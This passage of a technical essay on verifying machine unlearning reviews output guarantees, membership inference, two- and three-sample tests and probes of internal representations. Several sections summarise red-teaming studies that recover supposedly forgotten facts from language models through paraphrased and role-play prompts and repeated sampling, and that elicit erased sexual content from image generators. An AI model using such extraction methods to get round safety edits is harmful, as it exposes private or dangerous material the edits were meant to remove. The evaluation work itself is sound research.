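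They also compared a network certified by Koloskova and colleagues' method with a retrained one and found that the two relied on different parts of a forgotten image. This is weak evidence because two retrained networks might differ in the same way.

Supporters of this view warn that a company could forge the training records meant to prove deletion. They also object that a retrained model may still produce unwanted outputs. CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, still draws a recognisable SpongeBob, Darth Vader or Mickey Mouse on request. If the owners complained, the developer would have no offending images to remove, so retraining would change nothing. Their example of a language model that researchers had edited to forget the Harry Potter novels is less convincing. The model still produced names from the books, but nobody had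 retrained it without the novels, so the names may be left over from its original training.

### A guarantee stated in numbers

The alternative that Alkhatib and colleagues propose does not mention a retrained model. Somebody first chooses a grading function, which scores each answer on whatever matters in the application. An answer is admissible if its score reaches a threshold. An algorithm achieves (α, β)-output control if the unlearned model satisfies two conditions:

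Pr[answer to a retain query is admissible] ≥ 1 − α

Pr[answer to a forget query is inadmissible] ≥ β

The queries come from the populations that the retain and forget sets represent, and α is at most β. For the fox request, "admissible" could mean "correctly labelled". With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the classifier must correctly label at least 95 per cent of the other photographs and at most 1 per cent of the foxes.

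An auditor can check this with queries alone. Suppose the classifier recognises none of 299 randomly chosen photographs of foxes. A classifier that recognised 1 per cent of foxes would miss all 299 with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. The calculation no longer holds if the company tries many versions of the model on the same photographs and submits the best one. Alkhatib and colleagues recommend learn-then-test, a framework that tests each candidate setting against the target and corrects for the number of tests.

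The definition needs a small repair so that each condition has its own grading function. It currently uses the same function in both. That makes sense for correct labels, because the company wants them for dogs and not for foxes, but not for toxicity, because nobody wants toxic answers to either kind of query.

Conformal prediction provides a ready-made guarantee for the retain set. The classifier returns a set of labels instead of one, and the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The company proceeds as follows:

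1. Set aside 999 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to its true label.
3. Sort the scores and note the 950th smallest, say 0.8.
4. For a new photograph, return every label whose score is at most 0.8, which means every label with a probability of at least 20 per cent.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The score therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label. The argument works for any network, however large, and doesn't involve the weights.

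Conformal unlearning adds the opposite requirement for examples in the forget set, whose true labels must fall outside the prediction set with probability at least β. Calibration alone doesn't achieve this, so the company has to change the model and test it again. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that the original proposal for conformal unlearning offers no certified procedure for meeting the requirement.

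They also use conformal prediction against the retrained reference. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, retraining cut accuracy on the forget set from 84 to 33 per cent, but the prediction sets contained the true label almost as often as before. However, an uncertain classifier returns larger sets, and a large set can include the right label even if the classifier knows little about the photograph. An auditor would also have to check the size of the sets.

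### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over the removed data. If a company removes 20,000 photographs with β = 0.99, the guarantee allows the model to fail on 200 of them, and those could be all of one person's photographs.

The grading function also has to fit the request. If the company grades by correct labels, it must make the classifier mislabel Anna's dogs, even though a retrained model would label most of them correctly. A better grading function for her would measure whether an attacker can tell that her photographs were in the training data. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest controlling membership inference in this way. They see having to choose a grading function as an advantage because it forces the company to state which harm it is guarding against.

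On this view, any method that meets the conditions is acceptable, even lowering b_fox by a million, which satisfies the fox condition with β = 1. Alkhatib and colleagues explicitly allow filters and other measures that act only when the model answers.

They also consider the objection that data-protection law is mainly about how companies process data, so a guarantee on outputs may not satisfy it. They reply that people also want unlearning for other reasons, and that protecting the weights against attackers is a separate, complementary task. This is a large concession, because the EDPB's test for anonymity covers direct extraction from a model as well as queries.

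The most serious difficulty is that the guarantee assumes future queries will resemble those used for calibration. Someone trying to recover deleted data will deliberately choose unusual queries. Alkhatib and colleagues point to versions of conformal prediction for shifting data, but these generally need an estimate of the shift or a limit on it, and an attacker has no reason to keep to either.

### From readout functions to membership inference

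Tests on outputs began as a practical substitute for comparing weights. In 2020 Golatkar, Achille and Soatto published *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, which judged unlearning by "readout functions". A readout function takes a model and some data and returns a number, such as the accuracy on the forget set or the number of passes through the data that the model needs to relearn it. As Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, summarise the approach, unlearning succeeds for a readout f if

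KL( f(unlearned model) ‖ f(retrained model) ) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Comparing the distributions of one number is much easier than comparing those of millions of weights. A KL bound on the weights would cover every readout, by the post-processing argument, but a bound on one readout covers only what it measures.

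Later in 2020, the same researchers published *Forgetting Outside the Box*, which considered an observer who sees only a network's inputs and outputs. They bounded how much information about the forget set the observer could extract per query, so the total depends on the number of queries.

Membership inference became a standard test of unlearning. In a typical audit, the researcher applies one attack to the whole forget set and reports how often it fails. A high failure rate may reflect a weak attack rather than successful unlearning.

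For example, suppose the classifier is 97 per cent confident about Anna's plain dog pictures whether or not it trained on them. She also tagged a picture of a dog in a cat costume as "cat". After unlearning, the classifier is 60 per cent confident in that label, whereas retrained models are about 5 per cent confident. An attack that guesses "member" when confidence is above 90 per cent would label the costume picture a non-member. But an attacker who knew how confident retrained models are about that picture would see that the classifier had trained on it.

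Hayes and colleagues studied such per-example attacks in 2024. For each example x, the attacker trains many models with x and unlearns it, trains many others without x, and records the confidence of both groups. The attacker then computes

Λ(x) = p(observed confidence | trained on x, then unlearned) / p(observed confidence | never trained on x)

and guesses "member" if the ratio is large. Hayes and colleagues found that the attacks in common use had overstated the privacy that unlearning provides, in both image and language models. Examples differed greatly in how exposed they were, and some algorithms made certain examples safer and others more exposed. An average over the forget set hides this. But per-example attacks require a great deal of training, so an auditor who can only send queries to someone else's language model may not be able to run one.

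### Google's three-sample test

A two-sample test compares whole distributions. An auditor takes a group of unlearned models and a group of retrained ones and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, develop such tests from several measures of distance. The one that matches the definition of certified unlearning is the hockey-stick divergence:

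HS(U, R) = max over T of ( Pr[U ∈ T] − e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] )

Suppose some set of results T contains 30 per cent of unlearned models and 5 per cent of retrained ones. With ε = 1, the difference is 0.30 − 2.718 × 0.05, or about 0.16, so the algorithm can't satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning unless δ is at least 0.16. The difference is largest when T is the set of all results at least e^ε times as likely for an unlearned model as for a retrained one. Ribero and colleagues estimate this likelihood ratio from the samples and count how many results from each group fall in T.

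A permutation test then shows whether the divergence could be due to chance. The auditor pools the two groups, shuffles the labels "unlearned" and "retrained" many times and recalculates the divergence after each shuffle. The auditor rejects the claim that the two distributions are equal if the original divergence is among the top 5 per cent. If the distributions are the same, the labels are arbitrary, so this happens only about 5 per cent of the time. This reasoning requires the groups to be interchangeable, so it fully covers only ε = 0. With a larger ε, two distributions can differ and still satisfy the definition, and shuffling alone no longer guarantees the 5 per cent rate.

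Ribero and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and used four simplified unlearning methods to remove ten randomly chosen images. They produced 5,000 models for each method and split them into ten groups of 500 to repeat each test ten times. They also retrained models from scratch without the ten images but with slightly different settings, either half as many passes through the data or twice the batch size. These retrained models are safe by definition. With ε = 0, the hockey-stick test flagged them every time, because a change in training settings also changes the distribution. Raising ε to 0.1 made the results worse in one respect, because the test always flagged the models retrained for half as long but flagged pruned models in only one of ten runs.

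The problem is the hypothesis. It asserts that the unlearned models match one particular way of retraining, when any way of retraining would do. Ribero and colleagues would ideally test whether the models match some member of the set of all retraining procedures, but nobody has a practical test for that. They propose a relative test instead, with a third sample from the original model, which trained on everything. The hypothesis becomes

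distance(unlearned, retrained) ≤ distance(unlearned, original)

and the test reports a failure only if the data contradict it. The distance is no longer the hockey-stick divergence, because the statistics for a three-sample version of that don't exist yet. They use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar models are within each group with how similar they are across groups.

| Method | Flagged by the two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Flagged by the three-sample test |
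|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning the neurons most active on the forget set | 10% | 100% |
| Dampening the weights most important for the forget set | 10% | 100% |
| Training on random labels for the forget set, then on the retain set | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining, half as many passes | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining, twice the batch size | 40% | 0% |

Both groups of retrained models passed the three-sample test, and so did the random-label method. Ribero and colleagues stress that they used simplistic versions of the methods, so the table doesn't show how the methods would rank if experts applied them.

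The new test corrects the false alarms but sets a low standard. A model passes if it has moved just over halfway from the original to the retrained reference. It can also pass after moving too far. If the original is 99 per cent confident about a forgotten image, the retrained model 80 per cent and the unlearned model 10 per cent, the unlearned model is still closer to the retrained one, although its unusually low confidence reveals that someone removed the image. And because the null hypothesis is that unlearning succeeded, an auditor with too few samples will tend to pass every model. A certificate would need to presume that unlearning failed and require evidence that it succeeded.

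The test may also miss a leak that matters to one person. Ribero notes that MMD detects broad shifts well but can overlook a model that differs only when prompted in a very specific way. The test also doesn't suit the auditor with query access whom Ribero describes, because it needs hundreds of original, unlearned and retrained models. Other researchers have proved that common unlearning methods cannot in general match retraining, so a relative standard may be the best available. But it evaluates an algorithm in a laboratory, not the model a company has deployed.

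### Leaks that ordinary queries miss

Most tests show the model each forgotten item once, in its original form. Hsu and colleagues added slight noise to the forgotten photographs. For a photograph x with true label y, they calculate

r(x) = Pr[unlearned model labels a noisy copy y] / Pr[retrained model labels a noisy copy y]

and estimate both probabilities from 100 noisy copies. If the unlearned model recognises 60 copies of one of Anna's photographs and the retrained model recognises 40, the ratio is 1.5, which suggests that the unlearned model still knows too much about the photograph.

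In their CIFAR-10 experiment, more than 7 per cent of the forgotten photographs showed such an excess under a small amount of noise. On a smaller dataset, one method came within 3.2 percentage points of retraining, averaged over four standard measures, and the best method came within 2.6. Although these scores are close, the first method's ratio stayed above 1, while the best method largely kept its ratio at or below 1. The best method was Hsu and colleagues' own, which trains the model not to recognise altered copies of the forget set.

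Part of the excess may be due to chance, because two retrained networks would also disagree about some noisy photographs. Hsu and colleagues define the ratio for retraining as 1. Comparing two separately retrained networks would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

They also prove that some disagreement is inevitable even with an (ε, δ) certificate, but the minimum probability they prove is only about 3 in 100,000 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. They accept that a certificate on the weights also covers altered inputs, by post-processing, so their experiments are mainly evidence against audits that use only the original photographs.

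Asking a language model the same question repeatedly can be enough to recover information it was meant to forget. Many benchmarks make the model choose the most probable next word at every step, so it always gives the same answer. Deployed chatbots usually choose words at random, according to their probabilities. *Leak@k* (2026) reports that forgotten information reliably resurfaces under this random sampling on three widely used benchmarks. If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a fact, someone who asks 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

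A model's output probabilities can reveal more than its chosen answer. In the Anthropic study that 新智元 describes, researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25 per cent, the chance level. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. An auditor could have found this without access to the models' internals, provided the interface returned probabilities.

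*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, shows how much can depend on wording. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on TOFU's questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods add material to the prompt without changing the weights. As the forget set grew, these two did poorly on "forget quality", the result of TOFU's comparison with a retrained model. Several of the four methods that change the weights scored above 0.91, which means the comparison found little difference.

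Gupta and colleagues attacked the models produced by those four methods with 40 questions about two of the authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles, such as giving the attacked model a role to play or a passage to complete, and kept revising the prompts that failed. A third model scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, and the researchers counted every score above 0.2 as a leak. Between 72.8 and 84.3 per cent of the responses leaked, compared with 87.5 per cent without unlearning. Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95 per cent of the time.

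The attack figures probably overstate what the models retained. A threshold of 0.2 counts partial answers, and when the researchers checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict in seven. Some prompts offered multiple-choice answers, which a model can guess. The 87.5 per cent figure shows how little unlearning helped against these prompts, but measuring how much of the leakage is residual would require running the same attack on a retrained model. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some evaluations give the model new information during the test, and that results vary a good deal between tasks. The attack used forty questions about two invented authors, which is too few to establish how common such leaks are, but it does show that a model can do very well on a standard output test and badly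 on a harder one.

### A certified bound for image generators

A failed attack proves little, because a longer one might succeed. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this on three versions of an image generator, each edited by a different method to stop it producing sexual images. The attack success rate was zero for all three after 100 queries, but 8, 60 and 65 per cent after 10,000, and it was still rising.

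They therefore propose a certificate that covers a whole region of possible prompts. An image generator converts a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and produces the image from the embedding and some random noise. Mansi and colleagues start from the embedding x_c of a prompt that contains the unwanted concept and define the region around it:

S = { x_c + U·a : ‖a‖ ≤ r }

The columns of the matrix U are directions related to the concept, and r limits how far the embedding can move along them. Let p be the probability that the generator produces the concept when it receives an embedding drawn from S and fresh noise. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method computes a bound B from a finite sample such that

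Pr[ p ≤ B + m ] ≥ 1 − c

for a chosen margin m and a chosen risk of error c. To obtain the sample, a search procedure looks for nearby embeddings that still carry the concept. One classifier checks that they do, and another checks whether the concept appears in the resulting image. Both classifiers make mistakes, so the bound includes an allowance for their errors.

This is the kind of guarantee that Alkhatib and colleagues ask for, because it quantifies a specific harm without reference to retraining. Mansi and colleagues tested it on sexual and other unsafe images, artistic styles and celebrities' faces, with six unlearning methods. On average, the certified bounds were 16.2 per cent above the success rates of standard attacks, a gap they interpret as risk that the attacks had missed. Some of the gap may be missed risk, but an upper bound that allows for sampling and classifier errors would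 exceed the observed rate even if the attacks had missed nothing.

Mansi and colleagues define p as a probability over embeddings drawn from a chosen distribution, although they describe the bound as holding uniformly over the region. An attacker who finds the worst embedding in the region and uses it repeatedly can therefore succeed more often than p. The bound also doesn't cover prompts whose embeddings lie outside the region.

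### When better output tests are enough

Supporters of output tests can reply that every leak described here appeared in the model's outputs. The noisy photographs, repeated questions and rewritten prompts were all queries, and a test that included them would have found the leaks. On this view, the failures are a reason to improve output tests but not to look inside the network.

This view is right for people who can only query the model. Suppose that, for every strategy of choosing queries, the complete records of queries and answers from the unlearned and retrained models satisfy the (ε, δ) inequalities. Whatever a person infers about the forget set is a function of their record, so the same bound applies to the inference. The network may still hold residual information, but this person can't use it.

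The guarantee has to cover the whole record, because several answers together can reveal a difference that no single answer does. Suppose retrained models answer two yes-or-no queries by two independent coin tosses, while each unlearned model uses one toss for both. Each answer alone is a fair coin toss in either case, so a test of single queries finds no difference. But the two answers always agree for an unlearned model and agree only half the time for retrained models.

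Nobody can test every query. Even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each. Hsu and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to control disagreement over all slight alterations of the forgotten photographs, let alone over all possible images. A proof could cover every query, and a certificate on the weights is one way to obtain such a proof. Statistical guarantees cover only a stated population of queries. They give reasonable protection against accidental exposure, when ordinary users ask ordinary questions, but much weaker protection against someone who searches for the exceptions.

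A company can make the task easier by restricting the interface. If the interface had returned only the chosen letter, outsiders could not have compared the answer probabilities in the Anthropic study. Limiting repeated questions would reduce the risk from random sampling. The certificate would have to state these restrictions and would lapse if the company relaxed them.

The company must also keep the weights and activations private. If it lowers b_fox and returns only labels, its users will never see the label "fox" again. But an employee or thief with a copy of the weights can raise b_fox to its old value. A service that lets customers train the model further also gives them some control over the weights, even if they never see them. If the company publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies, so a certificate that covers only queries doesn't protect Anna from anyone who downloads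 one.

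## The view that verification must look at internal representations

Someone who downloads a classifier can read the activations at every layer, and these contain far more information than the predictions do. In the company's classifier, the head g reduces the 512 numbers in h(x) to ten scores. Supporters of this view argue that an auditor who sees only the scores can't tell whether the company removed the network's information about foxes or only stopped the head from using it.

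People also reuse feature extractors without their heads. A developer might take the company's network, discard the ten-class head and train a new one to recognise wildlife. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, point out that large networks are used in many such applications, so a check of the original predictions doesn't test the part that others will use. A certificate on the weights would cover the activations too, but most deep networks don't have one, so auditors have to measure the activations directly.

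### Identical outputs, different representations

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan prove that an unlearned model can give the same outputs as a retrained one on the whole training set while its representations have a different distribution. The proof uses directions that the head ignores. A head that turns 512 numbers into ten scores is a matrix W with ten rows, so there are at least 502 independent directions z for which Wz = 0. The proof takes a nonzero vector z₀ of this kind and a retrained model with feature extractor h_r, and defines a new feature extractor:

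h_u(x) = h_r(x) + z₀ for photographs in the forget set

h_u(x) = h_r(x) for photographs in the retain set

Since Wz₀ = 0, every score stays the same. But the representations of the forget set have moved, and a suitable linear measurement would detect the shift.

The theorem is correct, but it proves less than this view needs. Suppose the company really does retrain from scratch, then doubles every number in h(x) and halves every weight in the head. All the representations change, but the predictions stay the same for every possible photograph. More generally, the company could multiply the representations by any invertible matrix A and undo this in the head, because

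(W A⁻¹)(A h(x)) = W h(x)

The altered network fits the theorem's description because its outputs match the retrained model's but its representations don't. Yet it never trained on Anna's photographs, and doubling its numbers adds no information about them. The theorem therefore proves that a model's representations can differ from the retrained model's, but not that the model retains the deleted data.

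In the model constructed for the proof, the mismatch does show that h_u recognises the forget set, because h_u could not shift the set otherwise. But the theorem doesn't show that real unlearning methods produce such models. Yong and colleagues call the theorem "modest" and use it only to justify looking beyond outputs.

### Why changing the head is enough

There is a stronger argument in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, where Gao, Unal, Rangamani and Zhu start from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. If a classifier trains until it makes almost no errors on its training data, the representations in its last layer settle into a simple geometry:

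- All training photographs of a class have nearly the same representation, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, are as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
- The head's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
- The head therefore picks the class whose mean is nearest.

With only three classes, dog, cat and fox, the means would be 120 degrees apart. Suppose the company removes foxes with NegGrad, which trains the network to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set. Gao and colleagues assume that the representations stay where they are and work out where the head's weight vectors end up. If μ stands for a class mean, then

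w_fox = −(1 − γ) μ_fox

w_dog ∝ α μ_dog + β μ_fox

where α, β and γ are between 0 and 1. The fox vector has flipped and is now 180 degrees from every fox in the training data. The dog and cat vectors are closer than that, so a classifier that picks the smallest angle never answers "fox". The dog vector tilts towards the foxes, but if the tilt is small, dogs keep their label.

Lowering b_fox by a million also hides the class, but is an obvious trick. NegGrad, a standard unlearning method, produces much the same result if h stays fixed.

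To check that changing the head alone is enough in practice, Gao and colleagues froze the feature extractor h in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and applied seven unlearning methods to the head, removing one class at a time. With every method, average accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 94 per cent to 0.01 per cent or less, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed above 93 per cent. Because the feature extractor was unchanged, a model can have near-zero accuracy on a forgotten class while its internal representations remain completely intact.

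### Probing seven unlearning methods

The usual versions of these methods change h as well, so Gao and colleagues also measured what was left in it. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the larger ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They removed between one and twenty classes, and repeated each experiment with five to ten different choices of classes. After unlearning, they froze h and trained a linear probe on the full dataset, including the forgotten classes with their true labels. They tested the probe on new photographs.

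These are the average accuracies on the forgotten class when they removed one class from CIFAR-10:

| Model | How it works | Output | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Trains on everything | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| Retrained reference | Trains from scratch on the retain set | 0.00% | 77.35% |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the retain set | 47.67% | 89.71% |
| Random labelling | Trains on the forget set with wrong labels | 0.00% | 92.49% |
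| SalUn | Changes only the weights most important for the forget set | 0.00% | 92.57% |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest | 0.48% | 85.29% |
| SCRUB | Learns to disagree with the original on the forget set only | 0.00% | 74.79% |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the error on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set | 0.00% | 67.09% |
| SVD | Suppresses directions that the forgotten class uses | 0.00% | 61.80% |

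Random labelling is a complete success when judged by its outputs, but the probe detects the forgotten class almost as well as it did in the original network. In one run, output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few steps, while probe accuracy hardly changed throughout. Gao and colleagues also found that the head's weight vector for the forgotten class moved away from its class mean, while the other vectors mostly stayed aligned with theirs. They conclude that current methods mainly suppress outputs and don't erase representations.

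The retrained reference complicates this conclusion because a probe of its representations scores 77.35 per cent, even though it never trained on the forgotten class. Random labelling and SalUn score about 15 points higher than the reference, which is good evidence of residual information. UNSIR scores 8 points higher, but its results varied by about 7 points from class to class. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD score lower than the reference, so the probe gives no evidence of residual information in them. SCRUB is less than 3 points lower, which is well within the variation between classes.

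The other experiments give a mixed picture. The table shows probe accuracy on the forgotten classes, in per cent.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 3 classes removed | CIFAR-100, 1 removed | CIFAR-100, 10 removed | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 removed | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.00 | 75.00 | 75.90 | 60.80 | 66.08 |
| Retrained reference | 67.33 | 85.20 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 30.36 |
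| Random labelling | 90.25 | 79.00 | 72.08 | 58.00 | 57.82 |
| SalUn | 89.63 | 77.80 | 72.66 | 55.60 | 56.52 |
| UNSIR | 70.59 | 73.60 | 67.64 | 61.20 | 61.10 |
| SCRUB | 78.23 | 72.40 | 66.92 | 56.00 | 56.90 |
| NegGrad+ | 73.91 | 67.20 | 62.32 | 58.00 | 54.68 |

When one class was removed from CIFAR-100, the retrained reference scored higher than the original model and every unlearned model. When twenty classes were removed from Tiny-ImageNet, every method scored at least 24 points above the reference, whose own results varied by less than 2 points. This is likely because a network trained without those twenty classes has fewer similar classes from which to learn useful features.

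The finding that zero accuracy at the output gives no information about h therefore still holds after the comparison with retraining. There is also still evidence of residual information after random labelling and SalUn on CIFAR-10, and after all the methods in the twenty-class experiment. But the general claim that current methods hide information without erasing it does not hold, because the probe recovers no more information after some of them than after retraining.

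A probe can also score almost the same on the original model and the reference, which leaves little room to detect unlearning. Gao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a different type of network, vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Their reference started from the same pretrained network and then trained only on the retain set. The probe scored 97.71 per cent on the reference and 98.17 per cent on the original. Most of the information the probe needed evidently came from ImageNet pretraining, which unlearning on CIFAR-10 was not meant to remove.

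Yong and colleagues ran a similar probe on CIFAR-10 with aeroplanes as the forgotten class. Their retrained network scored only 45.14 per cent, and SCRUB was again close to it, at 46.02 per cent. SSD and Amnesiac had zero accuracy at the output but scored 70.24 and 74.68 per cent under the probe. POUR-P, which is designed to work on representations, scored 83.38 per cent.

The probe scores for the two retrained networks differ by 32 points because the procedures differed. Yong and colleagues started from weights trained on CIFAR-100 and scored the probe on the forget set itself, while Gao and colleagues trained from scratch, averaged over all ten classes and used new photographs. A probe's score therefore means little without the score of a retrained network put through the same procedure.

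Random labelling also passed Google's three-sample test of outputs, which suggests that a method can pass an output test while leaving a good deal of information in the representations. But the Google researchers removed ten random images rather than a whole class, and they used their own simplified version of the method, so the two results may not reflect the same behaviour.

### Tying the head to the representations

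To prevent the head from hiding a class, Gao and colleagues propose building it from the class means. It works with most existing unlearning methods:

1. Compute the mean representation of every class, including the forgotten one.
2. Measure each mean from their common centre, scale it to length one and use it as the head's weight vector for that class.
3. Freeze the head and train h with the chosen unlearning method for one pass through the data.
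4. Rebuild the head from the new means and repeat.

The head can no longer turn away from the foxes, so the network has to change how it represents them.

On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, the remedy's effect varies widely between unlearning methods. Probe accuracy fell from 85.29 to 31.16 per cent with UNSIR, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. Probe accuracy fell from 74.79 to 60.68 per cent with SCRUB, but rose slightly with NegGrad+. With random labelling and SalUn it fell to about 85 per cent, which is still above the retrained reference, although the paper describes the remedy as consistently better than retraining.

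Output accuracy also rises from zero, to 12.91 per cent for UNSIR and 80.70 per cent for random labelling. These figures are weaker evidence of failed unlearning than they seem, because the new head uses labelled photographs of the forgotten class. Even the retrained reference gets 47.06 per cent of the forgotten class right when an auditor assigns each photograph to the nearest class mean.

UNSIR with the new head has a different problem. Its score of 31.16 per cent is far below that of the retrained reference, so it has removed features that a network would have learned without ever seeing the class. A company that wants no trace of foxes might welcome this, but the result doesn't match retraining.

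### Shallow forgetting

In *One-Point Contraction*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) use the term "shallow forgetting" for cases where a model's answers suggest ignorance but the forgotten photographs still form clusters inside the network. They argue that most current methods produce it. To test for it, they use photographs outside the forget set to fit a linear map from the unlearned network's representations back to the original network's, then apply that map to the forgotten photographs. Across 14 methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, this brought accuracy on the forget set to within 5 to 15 per cent of the original.

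The map's success is in one way more striking than a probe's, because the map is fitted without any forgotten photographs, while a probe trains on labelled examples of the forgotten class. But the map leads back to the original network, which learned that class. A retrained network's representations might also map well onto the original's, since both networks learned from the retained classes, so the retrained reference needs the same test. The method is more useful for diagnosis than for attack, because someone who has the original network doesn't need to recover anything.

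The same caution applies to *FG-OrIU* (2026), which reports that models unlearned with existing methods recovered 15 to 70 per cent of their original performance on the forgotten classes after retraining only the head on the full training set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with one forgotten class, the retrained reference reached 82 per cent of the original model's accuracy under a probe. The experiments aren't directly comparable, but 70 per cent recovery does not necessarily indicate residual information.

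Jung and colleagues propose pushing the representation of every example in the forget set towards zero. The head then receives almost no information, so its predictions become as uncertain as possible. They explicitly prioritize forgetting over matching a retrained model. This would be the wrong result for Anna, because representations near zero would make her photographs easy to identify as the ones the company had removed.

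Research on language models uses similar words in a different sense. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls forgetting "superficial" if a model stops giving one phrasing of an unwanted answer but still gives paraphrases, and "deep" if it stops giving the paraphrases too. Six models that had gone through different sequences of training received the same unlearning treatment. Four forgot superficially and two deeply. An auditor could detect this difference from output probabilities alone, so the result doesn't show that auditors need to examine activations.

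### A larger test on ImageNet

Most of this evidence comes from small images and few classes, but Kim and colleagues used nine methods to remove 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Judged by the network's outputs, the best methods did very well. One of them, pseudo-labelling, trains the network to give each forgotten photograph its most likely remaining label. Afterwards, the network's accuracy was 1.0 per cent on new photographs of the forgotten classes and 76.9 per cent on those of the other classes, compared with 0 and 75.6 per cent after retraining.

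Kim and colleagues compared representations using centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same images. On Office-Home, a separate dataset of everyday objects, the original network's similarity to the retrained one was 89.8 out of 100, and pseudo-labelling raised this only to 91.6. All nine methods left the network more similar to the original than to the retrained one. Three of them, including random labelling and SalUn, produced networks that resembled neither and reduced accuracy on the retained classes to below 20 per cent. Changing only the last layer often gave outputs and representations close to those of full unlearning, which fits the argument about the head.

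The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The retrained network scores 100, apparently because it is compared with itself. Two networks retrained from different random starts would not match perfectly, and on CIFAR-10, Yong and colleagues found that their average similarity on the forgotten class was only about 80. Without a second retrained ImageNet network, nobody can tell whether 91.6 is too low. An unlearned network also inherits random features of the original training run, so it may resemble the original even if it retains no information about the forget set.

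Kim and colleagues chose forgotten classes that resembled those in another dataset, so that the retrained network had fewer close substitutes to learn from. As they increased the number of these classes from 100 to 300, the output scores of two leading methods, pseudo-labelling and DUCK, stayed high, but their representation scores fell. Random differences between training runs are a less convincing explanation here, because they would not obviously grow with the number of removed classes.

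They also used the representations to identify 200 species of birds, by comparing each photograph with its nearest neighbours. The original network's accuracy was 43.4 per cent, and that of the network retrained without 100 random classes was 36.9 per cent. The network that unlearned those classes by pseudo-labelling scored 43.3 per cent, almost the same as the original. The retrained network may have done worse partly because it was slightly weaker in general, since it also scored two to three points lower on the other datasets. Still, a developer who reused the unlearned feature extractor could recognise birds almost as accurately as with the original.

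### Individual photographs

All these experiments remove whole classes, so they are closer to the fox request than to Anna's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures aren't sensitive enough to detect the removal of a single photograph, which barely changes the overall arrangement.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and removed ten photographs of one class through unlearning. They then ran a membership inference attack on the networks' representations, using a nearest-neighbour classifier to distinguish the forgotten photographs from ones the network never saw, and compared its accuracy with that of the same attack on a retrained model. Unlearned models were generally less vulnerable to the attack when their weights in the second-to-last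 layer were closer to a retrained model's.

Their own method, SURE, trains a second network to distinguish the forget set's representations from those of unseen photographs of the same kind, and changes h until the second network can't tell them apart. This suits Anna's request better than pushing her photographs towards zero, because the classifier should represent her dogs as it would any other dogs it wasn't trained on. SURE resisted the attacks best of the methods they compared. However, ten photographs make a small test, and an attacker with better tools than a nearest-neighbour classifier might find more.

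## How representation-level tests work and what they have found

Every test of representations needs a null value, the result to expect when nothing is wrong. Some tests get it from retrained networks, which takes a lot of compute. Others derive it by argument, which takes less but is easier to get wrong.

### Similarity to ten retrained networks

Kim and colleagues had only one retrained network for comparison. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without the aeroplane class, each from a different random seed, and an eleventh that they held out as a check. Training the ten took just under an hour on one graphics processor.

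Their main score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose an auditor runs n photographs through two networks and writes the representations as the rows of two matrices, X and Y, after subtracting the average representation from every row. Then XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of how similar each pair of photographs is in the first network, YYᵀ is the same table for the second, and

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

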